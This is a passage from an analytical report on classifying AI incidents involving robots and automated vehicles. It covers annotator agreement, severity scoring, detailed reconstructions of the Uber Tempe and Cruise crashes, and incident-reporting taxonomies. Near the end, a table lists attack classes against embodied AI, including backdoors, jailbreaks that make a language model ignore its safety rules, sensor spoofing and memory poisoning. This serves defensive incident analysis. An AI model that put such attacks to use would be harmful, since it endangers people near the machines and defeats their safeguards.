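In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), three people and a language model judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from automated vehicles. A full match required both the right kind of victim and the right kind of harm. The scores are average kappas, this time with all disagreements weighted equally.

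| Decision | Between two people | Between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right kind of victim? | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Did the right kind of harm occur? | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Is the incident a full match? | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other about whether the harm had occurred, yet it did better on the final decision. This may be because the researchers had told it to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. That instruction would lower agreement on the harm question, which had three possible answers, but not on the final decision, where "indeterminate" and "false" both count as "not a full match".

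Chance could also explain the pattern, because three people form only three pairs. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check. They ran one older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, once. By default, its input was only the AIID's summary of each incident, not the news reports. The test also isn't independent of the MIT tracker, since Mylius was one of the researchers.

Other tests give mixed results. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks AI had affected in each incident. Its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, below the human annotators' level. Bieringer and colleagues tested their security taxonomy using a different measure, and found agreement of 0.71 among people and about 0.55 between people and a language model.

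The type of text also affects how reliably incidents can be classified. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to classify 6,297 technical security records and 342 press-style incident summaries, and treats the results for the summaries as less reliable. Robot incidents usually reach public databases as press stories, so good results on technical security records may not apply to them.

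The tracker's labels may also look more certain than they should. In CSET's first round of annotation, human annotators marked intent as "unclear" in 24 of about 100 incidents, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Of the 988 incidents with automated MIT labels, only 12 have intent marked as "other", the category for intent that isn't clearly specified. The definitions and incidents differ, but it seems unlikely that news stories have become that much clearer about intent. A model that almost always picks a definite label can hide the doubts that GMF's annotators have to record.

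### How severe was the harm?

Counting incidents gives a scratched bumper the same weight as a death, so CSET's first round included an overall severity rating, from "negligible" to "critical". The rating also covered harm that nearly happened, so an incident in which a robot almost killed someone could be rated "severe" even if the robot touched no one. To find only incidents in which someone died, a researcher had to combine the rating with a separate field for lives lost.

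The harm page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now lists 13 types of harm, each rated separately on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten are based on CSET's taxonomy, including physical harm and property damage. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, harm to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. If the Chicago robot broke the glass and hurt nobody, the incident might be rated "minor" for property damage and "negligible" for physical harm. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it can't be used to count minor injuries.

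An export of the tracker's data, from when it had ten types of harm, has three severity ratings for each type, or 30 per incident. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes the three ratings as direct, indirect and inferred. A researcher who uses only the highest rating could count a consequence that the model inferred as if someone had reported it.

That paper treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between levels. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding ratings therefore requires a judgement about how much each level is worth, which the total can obscure.

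### Testing the Embodied AI Incident Severity Index

In 2026 Failure-First, a project on failures of embodied AI, published a severity index specifically for physical machines. The project said the index filled a gap because the main incident databases did not rank incidents by severity, although MIT's tracker already rated AIID incidents. One analyst scored 38 incidents, with no peer review and no test of whether others would give the same scores.

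Each incident receives 0 to 4 points for each of five factors (physical harm, scale, autonomy, weak governance and likelihood of recurrence), for a maximum of 20. The table lists the five highest totals. The last column shows the sum of the harm and scale points only.

| Entry | Harm | Scale | Autonomy | Weak governance | Recurrence | Total | Harm and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 military drone, Libya, 2020 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 5 |
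| Tesla driver-assistance deaths, 2016–2025 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Amazon warehouse injuries, 2016–2025 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| Da Vinci surgical robot events, 2000–2025 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Vandalism and theft of delivery robots, 2019–2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 3 |

The da Vinci entry moves from joint fourth to first if only harm and scale count. The change shows how much the published ranking depends on the points for autonomy and weak governance, though neither order is the right one.

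Two ordinary accidents show the effect more clearly. By the index's definitions, the Chicago bus-shelter crash would score about 11 if it broke the glass: 1 for property damage, 0 for scale, 3 for autonomy as a delivery robot, 4 for governance because Failure-First sees a lack of rules for such robots, and 3 for recurrence because glass shelters are common. A factory robot that killed one maintenance worker would score about 9: 4 for the death, 0 for scale, 1 for autonomy, 1 for governance and 3 for recurrence. The broken shelter would therefore score higher than the death, though few people would call it the more severe accident.

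Failure-First's main finding is that governance matters more than harm. This is based on average scores across the 38 incidents of 1.9 for physical harm, 2.8 for weak governance and 3.2 for recurrence. But the averages depend on how the project defined each level. If a hospital stay scored 4 for harm instead of 3, the harm average would probably rise even though nobody had been hurt more seriously.

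The index also counts weak governance as part of severity, so it contributes to the totals by definition. To find out whether weak governance makes accidents worse, a researcher would have to compare the harm similar robots cause under strong and weak rules.

Failure-First also finds that the most autonomous machines tend to operate where there are the fewest rules. This is plausible, because regulators often respond slowly to new technology. But it means that new kinds of robot tend to gain points in the index twice, for autonomy and for weak governance, before they harm anyone.

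Another problem is that four of the top five entries are totals over several years, while the Kargu-2 entry is a single event. A total gets more points for scale and almost always gets the maximum for recurrence. If the other scores stayed the same, a single Tesla crash with one death would score 12, while the entry for ten years of deaths scores 15. Failure-First acknowledges the problem for the Tesla, Amazon and da Vinci entries and suggests scoring each year separately.

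Some of the scores rest on uncertain facts. Failure-First writes that the Kargu-2 attack "may have been" the first lethal attack by an autonomous weapon without human authorization, but gives it the maximum score for both harm and autonomy. The da Vinci entry relies on more than 274 deaths, some of which may not have been the robot's fault. The vandalism entry would probably fail CSET's test for AI harm, because people damaged the robots and the robots' behaviour did not cause the damage.

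The component scores are more useful than the totals. Failure-First describes a dataset with all five scores for every incident, so an insurer could look only at harm and a regulator could look for incidents where serious harm coincides with weak rules. The project recommends that two more analysts independently score all 38 incidents. Until that is done, a difference of one or two points is too small to rely on.

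### Why use several taxonomies?

The AIID hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is less of a problem than having several definitions of an incident. A definition can determine whether a company has to report an event, so conflicting definitions create conflicting duties. Taxonomies can coexist because people use them for different purposes. After the Chicago crash, an engineer might want GMF's classification of the technical failure, while the city might care more about CSET's classification of the property damage.

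A single taxonomy covering everything would also be slow to apply and need frequent revision as technology changed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy built around technology that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". With separate taxonomies, researchers can update the technical categories without relabelling the harm.

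This makes results difficult to combine. To find out which technical failures cause the most physical harm, a researcher needs incidents with both GMF and CSET labels. At the time of the 2024 counts, at most 188 incidents had both, and the number was probably lower because the two groups of annotators may have chosen different incidents.

Versions of the same taxonomy can have different categories. The MIT domain taxonomy has 23 subdomains on the AIID's page, 24 in the tracker's pilot and 25 in *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that uses MIT's categories to label incidents from the news. *RiskNet* also omits "other" from the causal fields, so every incident must have a definite entity, intent and timing. Differences between *RiskNet* and the AIID could therefore come from the categories as well as the incidents.

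Autonomy levels are especially easy to confuse. Higher numbers mean more automation on the SAE scale, but in CSET's taxonomy Level 1 is the most autonomous and Level 3 the least. A car with SAE Level 2 driver assistance is also at CSET Level 2, but a driverless robotaxi, typically at SAE Level 4, would be at CSET Level 1 if nobody was overseeing it at the time. Merging the two sets of numbers without converting them would classify the robotaxi as both highly and barely automated.

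*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of incident databases to find misclassified and inconsistent entries. Audits could correct individual labels, but taxonomies would still define their categories differently. Researchers comparing robot incidents across databases may therefore have to relabel the original reports under one scheme.

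## Why are robot and vehicle failures hard to classify?

Relabelling the original reports only works if they explain what happened, and reports on robots and vehicles often don't. Even with very good evidence, more than one label may fit. Federal investigators reconstructed a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, to within fractions of a second, but at least three labels still fit it.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

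Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car was a modified Volvo XC90. Uber's automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose aviation files were a model for the AI Incident Database (AIID), obtained Uber's data for the whole trip. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

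| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software labelled her | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Nothing |
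| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's path | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | No change | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator turned the wheel, which switched the ADS off |

The sensors detected the woman early, when she was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out which way she was walking. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it continuously labelled her a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label.

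Uber said it added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alert sounded until the second had passed. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it would only slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

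The delay looks decisive, but removing it alone would probably not have prevented the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had begun braking at once, with the braking building up at Uber's limit, its speed 1.2 seconds later would have been roughly

19.3 − ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 15.7 metres per second

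This is about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Police found it could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Uber's limits on braking therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research,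 a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. During the last three minutes she looked down towards it 23 times. Her last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, probably enough to avoid her or reduce the force of the impact.

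### Perception failure, design failure or human error?

An annotator could call the Tempe crash a perception failure because the software never recognised the victim as a pedestrian. It could also be called a design failure, because the automated driving system reported no sensor or system fault, and the software discarded the pedestrian's track, delayed braking and limited braking force because Uber had built it that way. "Human error" fits too, because the operator could guard against these weaknesses only by watching the road, and she wasn't doing so.

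Asking what would have prevented the crash doesn't produce a single answer either. An attentive operator probably would have prevented it, and the car's factory braking system did so in most of Volvo's simulations. Uber found in a simulation that its September 2018 software would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed the labelling, path prediction and braking rules by then, so the simulation can't show whether perception or design mattered more.

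Uber's safety practices make the "human error" label even less informative. About five months earlier, the company had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager. People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, so an operator's inattention was a foreseeable risk. This operator had already completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving.

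The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An annotator using MIT's causal taxonomy would have to reduce all this to "AI", "human" or "other".

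### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an inquiry that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients also included Cruise's owner, General Motors (GM), and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes none of GM's. This is a bigger concern for the findings on who knew what than for those on the car's movements, which Exponent could take from recorded data.

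The woman had entered a crosswalk against the signal. As she crossed the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. She cleared that lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. She ended up in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

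According to Exponent, the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent a braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. One of its front wheels ran over her before it stopped.

The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over, a manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a stable stop out of the way. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A wheel began to slip because she was trapped under the car, and the slip triggered another stop. Without that second stop, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

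It is hard to say which component failed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* cites Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. Yet Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Safety engineers call this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the system works as built but can't handle the situation. Although the car plainly did the wrong thing, a database field for the broken component would have to be left empty.

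Koopman finds several places where a better design could have helped. The robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but the software didn't account for that possibility. The robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably after the Nissan hit her. When she was close to the robotaxi, its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The robotaxi could also start moving again without waiting for remote staff, who connected when it was already pulling over. An annotator could reasonably label the crash a failure of prediction, tracking, sensing or procedure.

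### One incident or three?

The woman suffered three harmful events: the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi hit her and the robotaxi dragged her. The first would not be an AI incident by itself because a person was driving. The other two happened within nine seconds and involved the same car and victim, so an AIID editor would almost certainly create one record. NHTSA likewise asks for the events before, during and after a crash in one report.

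One record makes sense for counting injured people. But a researcher studying how often robotaxis move when they should stay put would need the dragging recorded as a separate event, because a label such as "collision with pedestrian" would hide it. With three records, the woman's injuries would have to be divided among them or counted three times.

Cruise made the dragging even harder to find by leaving it out of its accounts to regulators. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but a technical problem kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging. NHTSA received a copy of the video the same day,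 but Cruise did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

Anyone who classified the crash from those reports would have recorded that the robotaxi couldn't avoid a woman thrown in front of it, but would have missed the robotaxi's own most serious failure. Cruise later admitted submitting a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty. The omission limited what others could learn about the crash, but it isn't a second AI incident because people wrote the reports.

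### One event or a pattern?

A single crash can also be evidence about a whole fleet, because cars that share software can share a weakness even if only one has met the conditions that expose it. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty after failing to fully report crash involving pedestrian*, reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update a month after the collision.

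AIID incident 711 has the opposite problem, because its single record covers a federal investigation of more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes. Grouping them makes sense for someone studying the investigation, but a count of incidents gives the whole group the same weight as the Cruise collision, which injured one person.

Some patterns are visible only when someone groups the events. The NTSB reports that Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Each of these looks like an error by the driver behind, but together they could mean that Uber's cars often braked when other drivers didn't expect it. They could also reflect ordinary city traffic. To tell which, an analyst would need the cars' braking data and a comparison with human drivers on the same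 roads.

### Was the system engaged, and was it AI?

Uber's automated driving system was off at the moment of impact in Tempe. The operator had disengaged it by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds earlier, so a database that recorded only the system's state at impact would list the car as human-driven. NHTSA's current 30-second window would include the crash, but news reports rarely give such precise timing. The system can also be engaged without contributing to a crash, for example if another driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

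Even if the system was on, AI did not necessarily cause the harm. Uber's one-second delay was a fixed rule rather than learned behaviour. In the Cruise collision, a learned model contributed to the acceleration towards the crosswalk, but pulling over after a supposed side impact was probably a programmed response. Changing that response might have prevented the dragging without retraining.

Robots raise the same question. The Unitree H1's thrashing, for example, could have been an ordinary control problem even if the robot also had learned models. Because the AIID defines an AI system broadly, it can admit an incident without establishing whether a learned model or the control system was at fault, but someone who wants to repair the robot still has to find out.

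### Did anyone mean it?

The same event can be intentional in some parts and not in others. The Nissan's driver fled on purpose, but nothing in Koopman's account suggests that the driver meant to hit the woman. Cruise admitted falsifying a record with intent to influence an investigation, but nobody at Cruise intended the collision. If a taxonomy has a single field for intent, annotators need to know whose intent and which action it refers to.

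In two of the 37 Uber incidents, a person vandalised a stopped test car. The damage was deliberate, but the car's software played no apparent part in it. When someone deliberately deceives a car's sensors, the software's response contributes to the harm.

A malfunction can also look like interference. The changing labels in Tempe might seem suspicious to someone who saw only a list of them. But camera footage confirms that a woman was there with a bicycle, and the design of Uber's software explains why it failed to predict her path, so tampering isn't needed to explain the failure. Most public reports include neither footage nor labels.

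### The same outcome from different triggers

In AIID incident 145, a Tesla reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and tried to slow down. In incident 434, a Tesla that was allegedly driving itself braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. Both could be labelled "unexpected braking", but better recognition of traffic lights could fix the first problem without fixing the second.

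Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for tracing an incident to its causes. It looks for three kinds:

- System factors are choices made during development, such as the training data and the code around a model.
- Contextual factors are conditions in a particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The term does not imply that the system has a human-like mind.

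In this framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. Ezell and colleagues wrote it for software agents that browse the web, write code and make purchases, but much of it can be adapted to vehicles. In Tempe, Uber's car detected the woman in time. Its first serious error was one of understanding, because it failed to classify her correctly or predict her path. It then made a decision error by withholding braking. The lost tracking history was a system factor behind the first error, and the distracted operator was a contextual factor that left both errors uncorrected.

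The disabled factory braking could count as a system factor, because Uber chose to disable it, or as part of the context in which the ADS operated. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. Uber's safety culture is harder to place because the framework has no category for organisational influences, although an aviation scheme it was partly modelled on has a separate level for them.

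### How much do vehicle logs provide?

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include relevant parts of the activity log, the exact version of the system and basic information about its tools. Developers would keep fuller records and show them to investigators on request. Much of this already had an equivalent in Tempe:

| Information the framework asks for | Equivalent in a vehicle | What the NTSB had in Tempe |
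|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of each component | Sensor data, object labels, predicted paths and commands | Uber's records of the whole trip |
| Reasoning traces | No direct equivalent; labels and predicted paths come closest | Both, with times |
| System version and changes | Software version and update history | The version number and Uber's account of later changes |
| Means of reconstructing the incident | Replay or simulation | A replay of the sensor data, and simulations by Uber and Volvo |
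| Condition of tools | State of the brakes and factory safety systems | Volvo's recordings of the seconds around the impact |

Vehicle logs are in one respect better evidence than a language model's written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues warn may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The labels in Uber's log were the ones its software used to predict the woman's path. But the log does not show why the software labelled her a bicycle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. To find out, an engineer might have to rerun the same sensor data through the software with small changes.

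Driving logs also leave out much of what people did. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and police obtained streaming service records of a programme playing on her account. Uber couldn't tell investigators how often it checked its operators' behaviour on video, because it had kept records only of checks that found a violation.

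Access to data is usually the larger obstacle. The NTSB obtained Uber's data, but the AIID's editors work from public documents, and NHTSA's public files often lack even the narrative because the company has withheld it. In San Francisco, remote staff saw the woman on the robotaxi's bonnet within seconds, and Cruise had video of the dragging. Better logging would not have corrected Cruise's report, because the company already had the information. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their framework relies on companies to cooperate unless the law requires them to keep and share these records.

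### Is a single root cause the wrong aim?

Complex accidents rarely have just one cause. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the Cruise accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this narrowly true but incomplete. If the robotaxi had braked in time, it would not have hit the woman either. Checking whether the harm would have happened without a given factor will often identify several factors, with no way to rank them.

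Labeling a crash with a single cause can direct attention to the wrong remedy. If the Tempe crash were labeled only "human error", a company searching the database for software failures would not find it. The company might then build a system that also discards an object's history whenever it reclassifies the object.

The objection is convincing, but listing every factor can also make a database harder to use. Almost every vehicle crash involves a road, a regulator and someone who could have acted differently. If annotators recorded all of these, a search for "insufficient oversight" would return most of the database. Regulators also have to decide who must make a repair, and they can't do that from an unranked list of factors.

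The NTSB's format is a reasonable compromise. The agency names a probable cause, lists contributing factors and states what it ruled out, which in Tempe included operator fatigue and the car's mechanical condition. An incident database could similarly allow several causes per incident and attach the evidence for each. Researchers would then have to count incidents and causes separately, since the one death in Tempe would appear under at least three causes.

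Addressing even a well-supported probable cause may not be the best way to prevent similar failures. The NTSB traced the Tempe crash first to the operator's inattention, but it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. It sent two to NHTSA, two to the state of Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which it asked to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

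## How are recorded incidents linked to attack classes?

People who defend robots against attackers also study accidents that involved no attack, such as those of the Uber car in Tempe and the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, because an attacker might be able to cause the same failure on purpose. To use a record this way, an analyst has to assign it to an attack class, which is a group of attacks that share a target and a mechanism, such as deceiving a sensor. The analyst also has to judge how strongly the record supports the idea that someone could carry out the attack.

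### Which parts of a machine can people attack?

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers and sorts attacks by the part of the machine they target. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) also covers ordinary computer security weaknesses, such as weak passwords and unprotected wireless links. The table combines the two surveys and gives an example physical effect for each attack class.

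| Part attacked | Attack class | Possible physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Adversarial input: a change to a scene or signal that makes a model misread it | A car drives past a stop sign |
| Perception | Sensor spoofing or jamming: false signals, or interference that blocks real ones | A drone flies off course |
| Perception | Backdoor: a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model | A robot ignores an obstacle when the trigger is in view |
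| Reasoning | Adversarial input that distorts how the machine understands its situation | A robot enters a dangerous area |
| Planning | Adversarial input that disturbs the planned path | A vehicle steers towards an obstacle |
| Planning | Jailbreak: a request worded so that a language model ignores its safety rules | A robot carries out a prohibited task |
| Action and interaction | Manipulated commands or movements that get past a safety guard | A robot arm hits a worker |
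| Software and network | Takeover through a software flaw or weak password | An intruder drives the robot |
| Software and network | Interception or jamming of communications | A drone stops receiving its operator's commands |
| Software and network | Memory poisoning: false entries in a robot's stored experience | A robot keeps repeating an unsafe action |

Backdoors can also affect planning and action. Li and colleagues emphasise that errors spread from one part to the next, so a single attack can fit several rows. For example, if someone writes a misleading instruction on a sign, a robot may read the words correctly but reason incorrectly from them. An analyst should therefore record where the attack entered the machine separately from where it had its effect.

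An incident's outcome alone isn't enough to identify the attack class. A robotaxi might stop in the middle of a junction because someone has jammed its sensors, cut its network connection or put an object on its bonnet. A news report that mentions only a stopped car is consistent with all three, and with an ordinary fault.

Many of the attacks in these surveys would also be hard to carry out on a street. Li and colleagues list 29 methods for deceiving visual perception. Of these, 20 are "white-box" methods, which require full access to the model, and 15 alter digital image data rather than physical objects. Someone who tampers with a road sign would not normally have access to the car's model or image data. Only four of the 29 methods were tested on "real-world data".

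Xing and colleagues use "vulnerability" both for internal faults, such as worn parts and failed sensors, and for weaknesses that someone could exploit. Their examples include mechanical malfunctions in da Vinci surgical robots that forced surgeons to switch to open surgery. These belong in a list of robot failures, but they don't show that an attacker could cause a malfunction.

### Separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents

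Bieringer and colleagues designed their taxonomy for organisations that need to report attacks on AI systems. They began by asking twelve experts in areas such as AI security and governance what a report should contain. Their taxonomy has one form for vulnerabilities and another for incidents, and each form lists the identifiers of linked records.

Suppose a flaw in a delivery robot's vision software contributes to crashes in three cities. The flaw gets one vulnerability record, which links to three incident records. If the attacker in one city also used a stolen password, that incident links to a second vulnerability record. The manufacturer can then see every crash that involved the vision flaw, and that city can see both vulnerabilities involved in its crash.

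The next table fills in the main fields for the earlier example of a delivery robot that hits a cyclist because someone altered a road sign.

| Record | Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Model and intended use | An object detector that reads road signs, with its exact version |
| Vulnerability | Supply chain | Where the training data, model weights and code came from |
| Vulnerability | Attack | Adversarial input through an altered sign |
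| Vulnerability | Was the model the only target? | Yes |
| Incident | Physical setting | Yes, a public street |
| Incident | Access | The attacker could reach the sign but not the model or its training data |
| Incident | Security and fail-safe measures | A remote operator who could stop the robot |
| Incident | Attacker's intent | Evidence that someone altered the sign to mislead the robot |
| Incident | Harm | Injury to the cyclist |
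| Incident | Security impact | Integrity, because the system gave a wrong output |
| Incident | Generalisation | Other robots with the same detector may be affected |

The access field is especially useful for linking an incident to an attack class because it separates attacks that any passer-by could attempt from those that need an insider or a copy of the model. The supply-chain fields help identify who else needs a warning. For example, if the weakness came from a public dataset, other companies that trained on it may have the same weakness.

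The intent field also fills a gap in the definition of an AI security incident, which does not mention an attacker. Bieringer and colleagues included the field to check that an event is a security incident. If a dirty camera caused a robot's failure, the answer would be "no". The answer can be harder to find for an altered sign, because a teenager who puts a sticker on a stop sign may never have thought about robots. The robot would make the same mistake as in a deliberate attack, but the sticker would be vandalism rather than an attack on the robot.

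The taxonomy's main limitation for robots and vehicles is that it doesn't yet cover systems with several AI models or components. A robotaxi, for example, may use one model to detect people and another to predict where they will go. The delivery-robot example fits the form because only one model matters. Bieringer and colleagues are working on an extension for AI agents and have been collecting feedback from another 20 experts. Early reviewers also found the form bureaucratic and pointed out that a reporter may not know all the answers or want to share them outside the company. It is still undecided which fields should be compulsory.

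### Do people fill in the forms the same way?

To test the taxonomy, three of its authors independently tagged five incidents from existing databases. They could choose their own words for many tags, so Bieringer and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the tags two people share by all the different tags they used:

Jaccard index = shared tags ÷ all different tags

If one person tags an incident "camera", "altered sign", "street" and "injury", and another uses the first three plus "property damage", they share three of the five tags used, so their agreement score is 0.6. Across the five incidents, the scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. The three people disagreed most about harm, partly because two of them had much less experience of classifying it. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which there is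 no standard method for judging.

When the researchers tried ChatGPT on incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), its agreement with people was only about 0.55. They recommend using language models to support human annotators but not to replace them.

The agreement between the human coders is encouraging, but outsiders who have only the written instructions would probably agree less. The three coders had helped to design the taxonomy, and two of the authors had already tried an earlier version on 16 incidents and revised its wording. The Jaccard index also does not correct for agreement by chance, so 0.71 can't be compared with the kappa scores for other taxonomies. Because the score combines all the fields, it does not show how well the coders agreed on the attack itself.

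### The ETSI standard

According to Bieringer and colleagues, ETSI, a European standards body, chose the taxonomy in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging AI security information. In March 2026, ETSI published two parts of a standard for AI incident reports. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) is a framework that lets organisations find and share each other's incident records. While preparing it, ETSI's committee found a basic difference between the information people need for AI safety and for AI security.

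ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the common incident record, which is derived mainly from the OECD's reporting model. The record has a field for intentionality but no separate fields for the vulnerability, the attack or the attacker's access. The document does not cite Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy. Both documents list a third part, the "Security Container", where the taxonomy presumably belongs. A company that fills in only the common record might therefore report an attack without giving enough information to classify it.

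There are good reasons to keep incident reports separate from details of attacks. In the OECD blog post *safety and security are not the same*, researchers who have worked with Bieringer argue that detailed questions about attacks would get in the way of reports on accidents or human-rights violations. Details of an attack can also help future attackers. Publishing a widely known weakness helps defenders, but when few people know about a weakness, there is a stronger case for keeping it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. A public database may therefore list an attack for some time before it can include the vulnerability it exploited.

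### What do ATLAS, AVID and the Agent Incident Registry add?

MITRE ATLAS adds a shared vocabulary for what attackers do. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and its case studies describe attacks by the attacker's aims and techniques. An analyst can, for example, compare an attack on a robot's camera with an attack on a malware filter when both used the same technique. Some of the case studies are research exercises, so a technique label alone does not show that a criminal has used the technique.

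Figures attributed to ATLAS also need checking. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis that used an "AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset" credited to ATLAS and covered 500 adversarial attacks. ATLAS had only 31 case studies in July 2026, so the 500 attacks can't all be ATLAS case studies.

AVID adds records of weaknesses. These could be useful for robots because many manufacturers may build on the same vision model, so a weakness found in one product could matter to all the others.

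AVID, however, defines vulnerabilities broadly, dividing risks into security, ethics and performance. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a report about a model that rates the tone of texts and gives biased scores to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot, depending on the country named. This bias can occur without an attack. They also write that AVID focuses on weaknesses that arise during development and does not currently cover deployment, although the report they reproduce is labelled "Deployment". Someone looking for attacks on robots would have to filter the entries and then read them.

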